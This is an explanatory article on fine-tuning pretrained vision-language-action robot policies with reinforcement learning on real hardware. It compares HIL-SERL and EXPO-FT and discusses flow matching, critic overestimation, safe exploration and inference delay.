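# Reinforcement learning on physical robots starting from pretrained vision-language-action policies

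## Pretrained robot policies and learning by trial on a real robot

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In robotics, a policy is any rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. Engineers train the network on recordings of people steering robots through tasks, after which it can do many tasks passably but only a few reliably. A growing number of research groups now follow this training with reinforcement learning on the robot itself. The robot repeats one task many times, someone marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy towards the behaviour that succeeded.

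Reinforcement learning on physical robots is older than VLA policies, and it often began with a network that had not been trained to move an arm, so early trials were clumsy and sometimes violent. Starting from a VLA policy should change that, since its first trial already looks like an attempt at the task. Whether it does in practice, and how much protection the robot still needs, depends on how these policies work.

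### What goes in and what comes out

*Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reserves the name VLA for systems that generate the control commands themselves. The definition excludes a language model that picks "open the drawer" from a menu of ready-made skills. This matters for safety because an engineer can test every motion on a menu, whereas a VLA policy can command any motion the motors will carry out. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical design as an image encoder, a language-model backbone that combines the image features with the instruction, and an action decoder that turns the result into commands.

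One widely used vision-language-action policy is $\pi_0$, from the company Physical Intelligence (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024). The network takes as input two or three camera images, the instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints. None of these inputs measures force, so the policy can learn about pressing too hard only from images and joint angles.

The output is an action chunk, a sequence of 50 future actions, each a short list of numbers that commands the joints and grippers. Policies output chunks partly because the network is slow. Yu and colleagues report that $\pi_0$ takes 73 milliseconds to produce one chunk on a high-end consumer graphics card, while a robot that takes 50 commands a second needs a new command every 20 milliseconds. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a successor, $\pi_{0.6}$, whose 50 actions cover one second of motion. The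 robot carries out only the first part of each chunk, for instance 20 actions, before it switches to a new one. During those 0.4 seconds, its movements are based on an old camera image.

### From random noise to a movement

The action decoder of $\pi_0$ works by flow matching, a technique that trains a network to push random numbers towards a demonstrated movement. During training, the algorithm takes a chunk $A$ that a human operator actually produced, draws a block of Gaussian random noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, and mixes them in a proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

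$$X_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,A$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is pure noise and at $t=1$ it is the demonstration. In between it travels along a straight line with constant velocity $A-\epsilon$, and this difference is the training target that Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies*, give for the standard method. The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the robot's observation $o$, and training shrinks the squared error

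$$\left\| v_\theta(X_t, o, t) - (A-\epsilon) \right\|^2$$

When the robot runs, it has no demonstration to aim at, so the computer draws fresh noise, uses the network to compute a velocity, moves the numbers a small step in that direction and repeats. Black and colleagues use ten steps of size 0.1. Suppose one number in the chunk starts at −0.2 and its demonstrated value was 0.8. The velocity is 1.0, so each step adds 0.1 and the number reaches 0.8 after ten steps. Real demonstrators did different things in similar situations, so the network can only learn an average velocity over the demonstrations that fit the current mixture. That average is vague at first and becomes more precise as the chunk comes to resemble some demonstrations more than others. Diffusion policies, from which flow matching descends, produce a chunk in a similar way, by removing noise in stages.

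The starting noise therefore helps determine which of several plausible movements the robot makes. This is useful because if half the demonstrators reached round a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that produced one best guess would average the two and hit the cup. But successive chunks may also disagree. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes a robot that switches from one valid plan to another at the boundary between chunks, which makes the commands jump sharply and the motion jerky. Liu and colleagues trained a policy to continue its own previous chunk and measured gains of about 10% in smoothness and completion time over an earlier remedy, across five real tasks. It is unclear how common such switching is. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues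 found little sign of competing plans in the diffusion policies they trained. Where switching does occur, the robot jerks even without exploration, so a count of rough motions during reinforcement learning should be compared with the base policy's own count.

### Why imitation leaves the policy unreliable

Learning from demonstrations in this way is called behaviour cloning. Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrator's actions likely given the demonstrator's observations. It usually starts with a broad dataset (over 10,000 hours of robot data for $\pi_0$), followed by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations of the target task. The base policy is the policy at the start of reinforcement learning.

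Ten thousand hours is a lot of robot time but little data by the standards of language models. In *Parallels Between VLA Model Post-Training and Human Motor Learning*, Xiang, Jin and colleagues (2025) put the largest open collection at about 2.5 million demonstrations, fewer than the 8 million web pages used to train the language model GPT-2. They judge that VLA policies perform to a limited degree without further adaptation. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) go further in *EXPO-FT*, writing that pretrained policies consistently fall short of the reliability that real deployment requires. They have a reason to stress the problem because they are introducing a method to address it, but Xiang and colleagues reach a similar judgment in their survey.

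More data would help, but imitation would still suffer from compounding error. Demonstrations show what to do in situations that a competent operator gets into. A small mistake puts the robot in a slightly different situation, for which there is less training data, so the policy errs more and moves further from what was demonstrated. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical bound on this effect. If the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step in the demonstrator's own situations, the expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps can be as high as $T^2\epsilon$, compared with $T\epsilon$ if errors did not compound. The extra factor of $T$ arises because every step after the first mistake may go wrong too. With an error rate of one in ten thousand and a task of 100 steps, $T\epsilon$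 is 0.01 and $T^2\epsilon$ is 1. The paper's remedy, DAgger, has the expert supply the right action for the situations that the learner itself reaches. Letting an operator take over from a robot in the middle of a trial applies the same idea.

The worst case for imitation learning is worse on robots because their actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs tasks in which the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the physical system damps out small disturbances by itself. Policies that generate actions by diffusion or commit to chunks of actions can avoid this growth, as can training on demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. In the paper's simulation, plain behaviour cloning drifted badly, a diffusion policy drifted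 less, and action chunking reduced the drift further.

Action chunking is nearly universal, which *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) attributes to its stabilising effect on control. However, Lazzati and colleagues found that, on 90 simulated tasks, a policy that chose one action at a time from an observation several steps old did as well as one that executed whole chunks. They agree that chunking reduces compounding error, but much of the benefit seems to come from acting on slightly old observations, which would also slow a robot's reaction to contact.

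Clean demonstrations also contain few mistakes, so they show few recoveries. For this reason, Black and colleagues mix careful demonstrations with broader, less polished data. Imitation limits speed too, because a policy that imitates can at best perform as well as its demonstrations, as Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*. When plugging in an Ethernet cable, the base policy of Xu and colleagues usually succeeded, but slowly. It often approached the port, backed away, readjusted and tried again, sometimes through several cycles.

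### One trial, from start to reward

In the cable task, each trial starts with the robot holding the connector a short distance from a recessed port. In reinforcement learning, the *state* is the learner's representation of the situation, here a summary of the camera images and the position of the robot's hand. It is incomplete because the cameras may not show whether the plug has caught on the rim. The *action* is the next command or, for a learner that works in chunks, the next short sequence of commands. The difficult part of such a task lasts 5 to 20 seconds, or 250 to 1,000 commands.

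Nothing the robot does along the way earns anything. When the trial ends, a human supervisor records 1 if the plug is in and 0 if it is not. Practitioners call this a *sparse success reward*. The *return* of a trial is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, once for every step that passed before it arrived:

$$\text{return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

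With a single reward at the end, the return is $\gamma^T$ for a success and 0 for a failure. If $\gamma$ were 0.999, a plug inserted after 8 seconds (400 steps) would have a return of 0.67, and one inserted after 16 seconds would have a return of 0.45. So the learner speeds up even without an explicit reward for speed. The return doesn't depend on force, so ramming the plug in scores the same as sliding it in if both take the same time.

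The *value* of a state is the return the policy can expect from that state onward. The *action value*, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy, so it can be used to compare actions. An action's *advantage* is its action value minus the state's value. Many systems train two networks, a *critic* that estimates $Q$ and an *actor* that chooses actions. Training makes the actor more likely to choose actions for which the critic's estimate is high.

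A critic that hears one number per trial must work out which of several hundred commands deserved it. It does so backwards. For a chunk of ten actions, the training target is

$$\hat{Q} = \sum_{i=0}^{9} \gamma^{i} r_{t+i} + \gamma^{10}\, Q(s_{t+10}, a')$$

where $a'$ is the chunk that the actor would choose next. After the first successful insertion, only the chunk that ended with the plug in the port has a reward to show. In later updates the chunk before it inherits a slightly discounted share through the second term, then the one before that, until the approach itself carries a useful estimate. A trial of 400 commands contains 40 chunks of ten, so the news has a tenth as many links to travel.

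All of this experience goes into a *replay buffer*, from which the algorithm repeatedly draws training batches. *Off-policy* methods can learn from actions that another policy chose, which is very useful on a robot. The buffer of Xu and colleagues mixes trials by the base policy, trials by the learning actor and *interventions*, the stretches in which a human operator took over the controls. An algorithm that wasn't off-policy would have to discard most of this data after each update.

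### Exploration when the robot is real

To improve on the base policy, the learner has to explore by trying actions with uncertain outcomes. Exploration is easy in a simulator, which can run many copies of the robot in parallel, reset the scene with one instruction, and simulate collisions without damaging hardware. Practice inside a learned video model of the world, which *World-Gymnast* (2026) proposes, has the same appeal.

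Xu and colleagues note that every episode on a real robot takes time and every failure adds wear. In their Ethernet task, collecting five minutes of data on the critical phase took about 40 minutes of experiment. Much of the overhead in this kind of work is the *reset*, the return of the robot and the objects to a valid starting state. A robot that has just failed often can't do this itself. If the cable has slid behind the table or the plastic latch on the connector has snapped, a person has to fetch the cable or replace the part. A snapped latch is also irreversible damage, and the learner may have received only a reward of zero from that trial.

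How a robot explores matters as well as how much. If an algorithm adds independent random noise to each of 50 commands a second, the arm's inertia smooths most of it away, leaving a tremor that loads the gears but produces little useful exploration. If the algorithm instead shifts a whole chunk of ten actions in one direction, the arm makes a coherent move lasting a fifth of a second. A hand travelling at 25 centimetres a second covers 5 centimetres in that time, which is a long way inside a recessed port. Learning algorithms need coherent moves like this to find anything new, but the arm also carries more momentum when such a move is a mistake.

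### Safe exploration as a problem, 2016

Researchers had identified this difficulty well before VLA policies existed. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration as a research problem, at a time when much of the prominent work on reinforcement learning concerned Atari games. They noted that a bad experiment in a game loses some points, while one in the physical world "may destroy the agent or trap it in states it can't get out of". They too thought that a coherent bad plan might do more harm than random actions.

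The usual defence at the time was to write the dangerous cases into the program. A learning helicopter could hand over to a fixed climbing routine whenever it came too close to the ground. Such a mechanism, which sits outside the learned policy and limits, changes or stops its commands, is now called a *safety layer*. Amodei and colleagues granted that it works when few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance, but doubted that it would work in messier settings. A workspace with a cable, a port, two robot arms and a human hand reaching in to tidy up is already messier than open air.

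*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed using demonstrations to supply a baseline policy and limiting how far exploration strays from it, an approach that closely resembles the systems of 2025 and 2026. These systems use thousands of hours of demonstrations, and the limit is an *anchor*, a penalty or bound that keeps the learned action close to the one the VLA policy proposed. The paper also considered letting the learner explore freely in a region where even the worst action does bounded harm, which for a robot corresponds to a fenced workspace with soft objects. It expressed scepticism about asking a human to approve risky actions, since a learner may take too many of them, or take them too quickly for anyone to judge. A person cannot approve single actions at 50 commands a second, but can still watch the whole trial and take over the controls.

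*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines the problem more broadly, as minimising the undesirable behaviour or harm that an algorithm's learning process causes. It examines accidents with self-driving cars and attributes them more to people not engaging properly with the safety features than to how those features functioned technically. An emergency stop beside a robot arm also depends on people using it properly.

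### Failure, unsafe motion and damage

Reports of robot learning tend not to distinguish between task failure, unsafe motion and damage. A *task failure* is a trial that ends without reaching the goal, such as when the plug is not in the port when time runs out. An *unsafe motion* breaks a stated limit on contact, force, speed or workspace, whether or not it causes harm. *Damage* is lasting harm to the robot, the objects or the surroundings.

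Task failure, unsafe motion and damage can each occur without the others. A policy that hovers in front of the port for 20 seconds fails without moving unsafely. A policy that forces the plug in at an angle, with twice the permitted load on the wrist, succeeds and receives a reward of 1. An arm that swings out of its workspace through empty air has moved unsafely but damaged nothing, and a connector can wear out after several hundred insertions that all stayed within limits. A rising success rate therefore doesn't show that the robot is getting gentler, and a run with no broken parts may be due to luck or sturdy equipment. Xiang and colleagues include stability and safety, alongside success, among the measures for judging an adapted VLA policy, but unsafe motion is defined by stated limits, so a group that sets no force limit can't count force violations.

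### What a good starting policy should change

The case for expecting pretraining to protect the hardware is simple. A base policy that already succeeds some of the time supplies rewarded trials from the first hour, so learning should need fewer trials in all. Its proposals resemble the movements of a careful human operator, so small variations around them should seldom produce a wild swing. One can write the expected number of damaging events as

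$$N \times u \times d$$

where $N$ is the number of trials, $u$ the average number of unsafe motions per trial and $d$ the chance that an unsafe motion breaks something. (Gradual wear comes on top, and grows with the number of trials and the force in each.) Pretraining should lower $N$ and $u$.

This argument is incomplete because exploration is meant to move the robot away from the demonstrations. Compounding error shows that the base policy's proposals are reliable only near them. A learner that has found a faster approach to the port may reach states where the proposal its actions are kept close to is a poor guess.

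Pretraining may also raise $d$, because people use a better starting point to attempt harder tasks. Dong and colleagues have a robot strike a pool ball into a pocket. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which builds on their system, moves on to kicking in table soccer, balancing a ball and picking up moving objects. Even the Ethernet task requires a firm push. When the first attempt failed, the trained policy of Xu and colleagues kept pushing and wiggled the connector until it went in, which none of the demonstrations had shown. This was quicker than backing off, but it may have been harder on the port, which the success rate doesn't measure.

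Starting from a pretrained policy can reduce unsafe motions without reducing breakages if the task is also faster, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a learner that starts from scratch needs 1,000 trials, makes an unsafe motion in one of every ten, and has a 1% chance of breaking something each time it does, the result is 100 unsafe motions and one expected breakage. If a learner that starts from a VLA policy needs 400 trials and makes an unsafe motion in one of every twenty, but works on a faster task where the chance of breakage is 5%, the result is 20 unsafe motions and again one expected breakage. Comparing a run from scratch on a slow insertion with a pretrained run on a pool shot would not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the runs differ in too many other ways. That would require running both learners on the same robot and task, under the same limits on speed and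 force, and counting unsafe motions and breakages as well as successes.

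## HIL-SERL and EXPO-FT: training with and without a pretrained policy

Robots could learn delicate assembly by trial and error before researchers gave them a pretrained policy to start from. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Berkeley, presented HIL-SERL, short for human-in-the-loop sample-efficient robotic reinforcement learning. The system taught robot arms to fit a memory card into a computer motherboard, assemble an IKEA shelf and whip a block out of a Jenga tower. *Science Robotics* later published the work, according to Tech Briefs, and researchers still use it as a baseline, for example in *ReF-HIL* (2026). Because HIL-SERL learned these tasks without a VLA policy, any claim that starting from one makes learning on a robot quicker or gentler should be tested against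 its results.

HIL-SERL trains *from scratch* in the sense that it does not start from a pretrained robot policy. However, its image encoder, which compresses each camera picture into a list of numbers, was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Operators also provide 20 to 30 demonstrations of each task. Only the network that chooses the robot's movements starts with random weights. It has two hidden layers of 256 units, making it far smaller than a VLA policy with billions of parameters, and it outputs one command at a time, ten times a second.

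### Learning from scratch with a person at the controls

To set up the reward, an operator first steers the robot for about five minutes, collecting about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else. These are used to train a classifier that gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete. Demonstrations of the task go into one replay buffer and the robot's own trials into another. The learning algorithm, an off-policy method called RLPD, draws half of every training batch from each buffer, so the critic keeps training on successes early on, when the robot almost never succeeds.

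To explore, the actor outputs an average and a spread for each command, and the computer draws the command at random from the bell curve they define. The training objective rewards a wide spread as well as a high value, which keeps the actor trying different things until something works. After training on the memory card task, the spread was still about 0.6 at the start of the approach, on a scale where commands run from −1 to 1, and it shrank quickly as the card neared the slot. An untrained actor has not learned to be careful near the slot, so a compliant controller underneath the policy has to limit how hard the arm can push.

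The operator watches the trials and takes over when the robot gets stuck or heads for a state from which it can't recover, using a SpaceMouse, a desktop knob that moves and twists in all directions. The corrections go into both buffers, so training samples them more often than the robot's own experience. Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved fastest when the operator made short, specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. They warn against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, because this makes the critic overestimate values and can destabilise training. A likely reason is that these successes depend on the operator's skill, so the critic assigns high values to similar actions even though the policy can't yet complete the task from there.

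HIL-SERL trained twelve policies, and each succeeded in all 100 of its test trials. Each policy took between 1 and 2.5 hours to train, except the one for fitting a timing belt over two pulleys, which took 6 hours. Imitation learning had an average success rate of 49.7% on the same tasks. For most tasks, the imitation baseline was HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the operator decides when to take over and the policy imitates the corrections. It received about as much human data as HIL-SERL. The HIL-SERL policies were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 seconds for imitation learning.

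HIL-SERL's results depended on human help. Without demonstrations or corrections, it scored 0% on all three tasks the researchers tried. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it scored 48% on the memory card task, 0% on fitting a panel to a car dashboard and 100% on flipping an object in a pan. Luo and colleagues define the intervention rate as the share of time steps in a trial under human control. In the full system, this rate started high and fell to zero by the end of training.

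HIL-SERL also reports that training on the motherboard did not damage its components, and that the computer booted after the robot had assembled it. Booting is a weak test, since a contact can wear considerably before a computer fails to start. Still, these results are some evidence that a robot can learn without a pretrained policy and not wreck fragile parts. The operator and the controller protected the parts during the early trials, when the policy could not.

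The tasks were narrow, however. The memory card started within a range of 4 centimetres and 6 degrees, and a solid-state drive within 2 centimetres and 1 degree. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not randomise extensively or test the policies in unstructured environments. A small network can learn one approach to one slot in an hour or two, but it has more to learn if the object can start anywhere on the table.

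One of their baselines, *residual reinforcement learning*, resembled the systems that build on VLA policies. An imitation policy proposes an action, and a second network learns a correction to add to it. Starting from a policy cloned from 200 demonstrations, this method scored 97% on the pan task but 0% on the memory card and dashboard tasks. Luo and colleagues attribute the failures to the imitation policy, which was poor at precise work. If they are right, correcting a weak policy's proposals can be worse than learning without them, and the method should do better with a stronger base policy.

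### How EXPO-FT chooses an action

Dong and colleagues at Stanford University introduced EXPO-FT in May 2026. It starts from $\pi_{0.5}$, a pretrained VLA policy that Physical Intelligence released between $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.6}$. The learning algorithm comes from *EXPO* (2025), which combines a large policy trained by imitation with a small one that edits its actions. EXPO-FT extends this algorithm to action chunks and human corrections.

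The reason for having two policies is practical. An actor normally improves by following the critic's gradient, which indicates how each weight should change to raise the critic's estimate. In a flow-matching policy, that gradient would have to pass back through every step from noise to movement, in a network with billions of parameters, and such training tends to be slow and unstable. EXPO-FT lets the VLA policy keep learning by imitation and leaves the pursuit of reward to the small *edit policy*. A decision then works as follows:

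1. The VLA policy generates 8 action chunks from the same observation, each from different random noise.
2. The edit policy proposes a change to each chunk, within a fixed bound, and adds it to the commands.
3. The critic estimates the value of all 16 candidates, the 8 originals and the 8 edited versions.
4. The robot executes the first 4 or 8 commands of the candidate with the highest estimate, then looks again.

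Write $a$ for a chunk, $\hat a$ for the edit and $s$ for the state. The edit policy learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s,\,a+\hat a)\;-\;\alpha \log \pi_{\text{edit}}(\hat a \mid s,a)\,\big], \qquad -\beta \le \hat a \le \beta$$

The first term favours edits to which the critic assigns a high value. The second rewards randomness. If the edit policy produces nearly the same edit every time, the logarithm is large and the loss rises, so the policy keeps varying its edits unless the critic assigns one of them a clearly higher value. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms and is adjusted automatically during training.

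The critic minimises the squared gap between its estimate for the executed chunk and a target built from what happened next:

$$\mathcal{L}_{Q} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma^{C} Q'(s_{\text{next}},\,a^{*}) - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $C$ is the number of commands executed, $Q'$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, and $a^{*}$ is the best-scoring candidate in the next state, chosen the same way as on the robot.

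EXPO-FT explores partly through the VLA policy's random noise, which selects among movements the policy is already likely to produce, and partly through random edits, which can produce movements that no demonstrator made. The operator also contributes by overwriting individual commands within a chunk.

The bound $\beta$ anchors the edited actions to those of the VLA policy. Dong and colleagues set it to 0.05 for precise tasks, such as inserting a plug, and 0.2 for more forgiving ones, such as scooping candy. Suppose commands run from −1 to 1 and a full command moves the hand at 25 centimetres a second. An edit of 0.05 then changes the speed by 1.25 centimetres a second. If the edit is in the same direction for all eight commands, which take 0.8 seconds, the hand ends up 1 centimetre from where the VLA policy would have put it, or 4 centimetres with an edit of 0.2.

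This anchor has two weaknesses as a protection for the hardware. It limits changes in commanded velocity rather than force, so a spatula already touching the pan may press much harder after a small downward edit if the controller doesn't yield. The anchor also moves during training, because the VLA policy keeps imitating experience from the replay buffer. A successful edit can become part of the policy's later proposals, and new edits then start from there. Small edits can therefore add up and take the robot far from the original demonstrations. This is useful for learning, but $\beta$ doesn't bound how far the final behaviour departs from the base policy.

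### When the critic is wrong

Choosing the action with the highest of 16 estimates is known to favor overrated actions, because an action can rank first either because it is good or because the critic's estimate is too high. The following made-up example has four candidates and two critics, and each critic's errors average to zero.

| Candidate | True value | Critic A | Critic B | Lower estimate |
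|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Using critic A alone, the robot would choose candidate 4, whose estimated value is 0.72 but whose true value is 0.52, the lowest of the four. Critic A's errors average zero across the four candidates, but choosing the highest estimate selects the candidate it overestimates most.

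The overestimate grows with the number of candidates. If all 16 had a true value of 0.60 and the critic made independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest estimate would average about 0.78. This inflated estimate then enters the critic's training target. With a discount of 0.99 per command, the target for the preceding chunk of eight commands would be 0.72 instead of the correct 0.55. Part of the error then passes to the chunk before that, and so on back to the start of the trial.

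Dong and colleagues counter this by training ten critics. For every training target, the algorithm draws two at random and uses the lower estimate. In the example, this rule selects candidate 1 and values it at 0.62, a little below its true value of 0.70. An action now receives an inflated value only if both critics overestimate it. That can still happen, since all ten learn from the same replay buffer and may make the same errors on actions that the robot has never tried.

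If the critic overestimates an action, a failed attempt corrects the estimate, because the failure enters the buffer with a reward of zero. Each correction takes a trial on the physical robot, and critics' estimates are often least accurate for unfamiliar actions. The edit bound also helps here, because it stops the edit policy from searching the whole range of possible commands for ones the critic overrates. A larger $\beta$ widens that search, so it carries a risk beyond letting the hand travel farther.

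### Eight tasks and about 19 minutes each

Before online learning, Dong and colleagues check whether $\pi_{0.5}$ can already do the task at a reasonable rate. If it can't, they collect demonstrations and apply SFT until it succeeds around 40% of the time or more. The number of demonstrations ranged from 10, for picking up a cube, to 40, for hanging the first bulb of a string of lights on a nail. The other tasks were hanging a second bulb, plugging in the lights, flipping a 3D-printed fried egg with a spatula, scooping candy from one container to another, inserting a flower into a wine bottle, and potting a pool ball. After SFT and before reinforcement learning, the policies succeeded in 14 to 23 of 30 trials.

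Rule-based detectors supplied the reward, for instance by checking whether the lights had come on. A person could intervene with a SpaceMouse. Most interventions came in the early trials, and the rate eventually fell to zero. The researchers note that updating the policy after each trial or batch of trials suits the safety requirements of deployment better than updating after every command, presumably because the robot's behaviour doesn't change halfway through a movement.

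EXPO-FT succeeded in 30 of 30 test trials on every task, after an average of 19.1 minutes of online robot data. The fastest tasks took 14 minutes and the slowest, hanging the second bulb, took 35. Thirty successes in a row don't rule out an occasional failure. But SFT averaged 20.5 out of 30 across the eight tasks, and the improvement over it is too large and consistent to be luck.

These 19 minutes are not directly comparable with the hours that HIL-SERL needed, because the two figures measure different things. EXPO-FT trained for 8,000 to 20,000 commands per task at ten commands a second, or 13 to 33 minutes, so its reported times seem to count the robot's motion and leave out resets and computation. Luo and colleagues include scripted motions, planned stops and computation in HIL-SERL's hours. Their memory-card policy used 32,000 commands, or 53 minutes of motion, in 1.5 hours of training.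 A typical HIL-SERL task took about 30,000 commands and a typical EXPO-FT task about 10,000, so the difference is a factor of three in commands and about five in clock time, though the tasks were different.

Dong and colleagues also ran HIL-SERL and DSRL on four of their own tasks. DSRL freezes the VLA policy and learns which starting noise to feed it. The table gives successes out of 30.

| Task | SFT | HG-DAgger | DSRL | HIL-SERL | HIL-SERL, longer run | EXPO-FT |
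|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip egg | 16 | 18 | 15 | 13 | – | 30 |
| Pick up cube | 22 | 26 | 24 | 0 | 27 | 30 |
| Pool shot | 23 | 14 | 25 | 1 | 13 | 30 |
| Insert flower | 14 | 24 | 12 | 8 | – | 30 |
| Average | 18.8 | 20.5 | 19 | 5.5 | – | 30 |

HIL-SERL scored 100% on every task in its own paper but averaged 5.5 out of 30 in this comparison. Training time explains part of the difference. With longer runs, HIL-SERL improved from 0 to 27 on the cube, so it could learn that task with more training, but it reached only 13 on the pool shot.

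The starting positions also varied more than in HIL-SERL's original tasks, where they differed by a few centimetres. The cube could lie anywhere on the work surface, and the egg anywhere in about two thirds of the pan. Dong and colleagues attribute HIL-SERL's poor results to this wider range of starting states, though the method was also running on a short budget.

HG-DAgger did worse than SFT on the pool shot, with 14 successes to SFT's 23, even though it started from the same kind of policy and received human corrections. It's hard to demonstrate a precise strike by nudging a knob while the cue is moving, and a policy that only imitates cannot distinguish good corrections from bad ones. EXPO-FT also receives imperfect corrections, but its critic learns from how the trial ended.

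### What pretraining contributed

HIL-SERL averages 5.5 and EXPO-FT averages 30, but the two systems differ in more than whether they start from a VLA policy. HIL-SERL has a small actor that outputs one command at a time, while EXPO-FT chooses among 16 action chunks and continues to train a large policy by imitation. They also update their networks on different schedules. Any of these differences could account for some of the gap, so the comparison is not strong evidence for starting from a VLA policy.

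DSRL also started from $\pi_{0.5}$ but averaged 19 out of 30, about the same as SFT without any reinforcement learning. Starting from a pretrained policy evidently does not guarantee fast learning. Dong and colleagues attribute the result to DSRL's restriction to movements that the VLA policy can already produce. But DSRL also received no human corrections, so this restriction may not be the only cause.

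The EXPO-FT paper comes closer to isolating the effect of pretraining with an ablation, which removes one component of a system to see how performance changes. The ablation kept the rest of EXPO-FT the same but did not initialise the base policy from a pretrained VLA. This version learned more slowly but still reached 30 out of 30. The paper concludes that pretraining accelerates learning but isn't strictly necessary for it.

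This result does not fit well with their explanation of why HIL-SERL struggled. On the egg task, they credit the pretrained VLA's rich representations for handling varied starting positions. But a version of EXPO-FT without those representations also reached a perfect score in the ablations, which they ran on the cube task, the egg task or both. Much of EXPO-FT's advantage over HIL-SERL therefore probably comes from the algorithm, with pretraining adding speed.

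The ablation leaves out the flower, plug and pool shot tasks, where a bad early trial could bend a stem or drive the cue into the table. Removing the pretrained weights also does not remove all prior knowledge, because EXPO-FT puts its demonstrations in the replay buffer before online learning begins. Even a randomly initialised network should have had something to imitate. *EXPO* assumes a reasonable starting point too, from data or from a policy, and leaves a completely uninformed start to future work.

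Faster learning should reduce the number of trials the robot has to run. The ablation compared training with and without the pretrained policy on the same robot and tasks, using the same algorithm, so it could also have shown whether pretraining makes each trial gentler on the hardware. But its results are success rates and learning speeds, which don't measure how rough the early trials were.

Removing the interventions had a similar effect to removing pretraining. With half as many interventions, or none, EXPO-FT needed substantially more steps but eventually reached 30 out of 30. HIL-SERL, by contrast, failed completely on the dashboard task without corrections. This contrast is thin evidence that a pretrained policy replaces the human teacher, because EXPO-FT's ablation tasks were picking up a cube and flipping an egg, and HIL-SERL also managed its own flipping task without corrections,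 given 200 demonstrations. Neither ablation task resembles aligning several pins at once, which is where HIL-SERL needed human corrections most.

Dong and colleagues suggest that a group can intervene less and run the robot longer, or the reverse, depending on whether an operator is available. That is reasonable for learning, but an operator also stops motions that are about to cause harm. A run with fewer interventions has more trials and less protection in each, which hardly matters with a foam cube but might with a glass bottle.

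When the VLA policy was frozen and only the edit policy and the critic could learn, EXPO-FT did not reach 30 out of 30 within the same amount of interaction. This fits the moving-anchor account. With a frozen policy, the robot can choose among the original proposals and adjust them slightly, but useful adjustments never become new proposals. A frozen policy would be easier to reason about, because every chunk stays within $\beta$ of something the original VLA policy generated, but EXPO-FT gives up that guarantee to learn faster.

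Another ablation varied how many commands the robot executes before observing the scene again and choosing a new chunk. During reinforcement learning, 4 and 8 commands worked about equally well, and 16 worked worse. At ten commands per second, the robot moves for 1.6 seconds without a new observation when it executes 16 commands.

### Inference delay and moving objects

While a VLA policy computes its next chunk of actions, an egg in a pan stays roughly where it is, but a block on a turntable keeps moving. At 20 centimetres a second, the block travels more than 3 centimetres in a sixth of a second, so the gripper closes where the block used to be.

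The Stanford group addressed this problem in September 2026 in *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, which introduces Real-Time EXPO-FT. Their base policy, again $\pi_{0.5}$, took about 67 milliseconds to produce an action on their server. On three of their four tasks, they added 100 milliseconds to simulate the delay from a larger model or a weaker computer. At 30 commands a second, the total delay of 167 milliseconds equals five commands.

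Delay affects learning as well as control. The critic learns the value of taking an action in a given state, and the algorithm assumes that the actor chose the action in response to that state, but with a delay the actor was responding to an earlier one. If the gripper misses because the block has moved on, the critic may lower its estimate for a grasp that would have worked on time, and the policy can't learn precise timing from such errors.

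Real-Time EXPO-FT splits the work between the slow VLA policy and the fast edit policy. While the robot executes its current chunk, the VLA policy computes candidates for the next one. It takes as input the commands the robot will execute in the meantime, so that the new movement continues smoothly from them, a technique known as real-time chunking. When the next chunk is due, the edit policy adjusts each candidate using the latest observation, and the critic selects the chunk to execute. The edit policy is small enough to run with almost no delay.

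The robot still commits to eight commands at a time, which take 0.27 seconds to execute. The last command is based on an observation about 0.23 seconds old, compared with 0.4 seconds without the late edit.

The group also increased the number of candidates to 64 (32 proposals and their edited versions) because the tasks were so random. With the hypothetical errors above, the highest of 64 estimates would average about 0.83 for actions truly worth 0.60. Real-Time EXPO-FT uses the lower estimate from two randomly drawn critics both when choosing the robot's action and when computing training targets.

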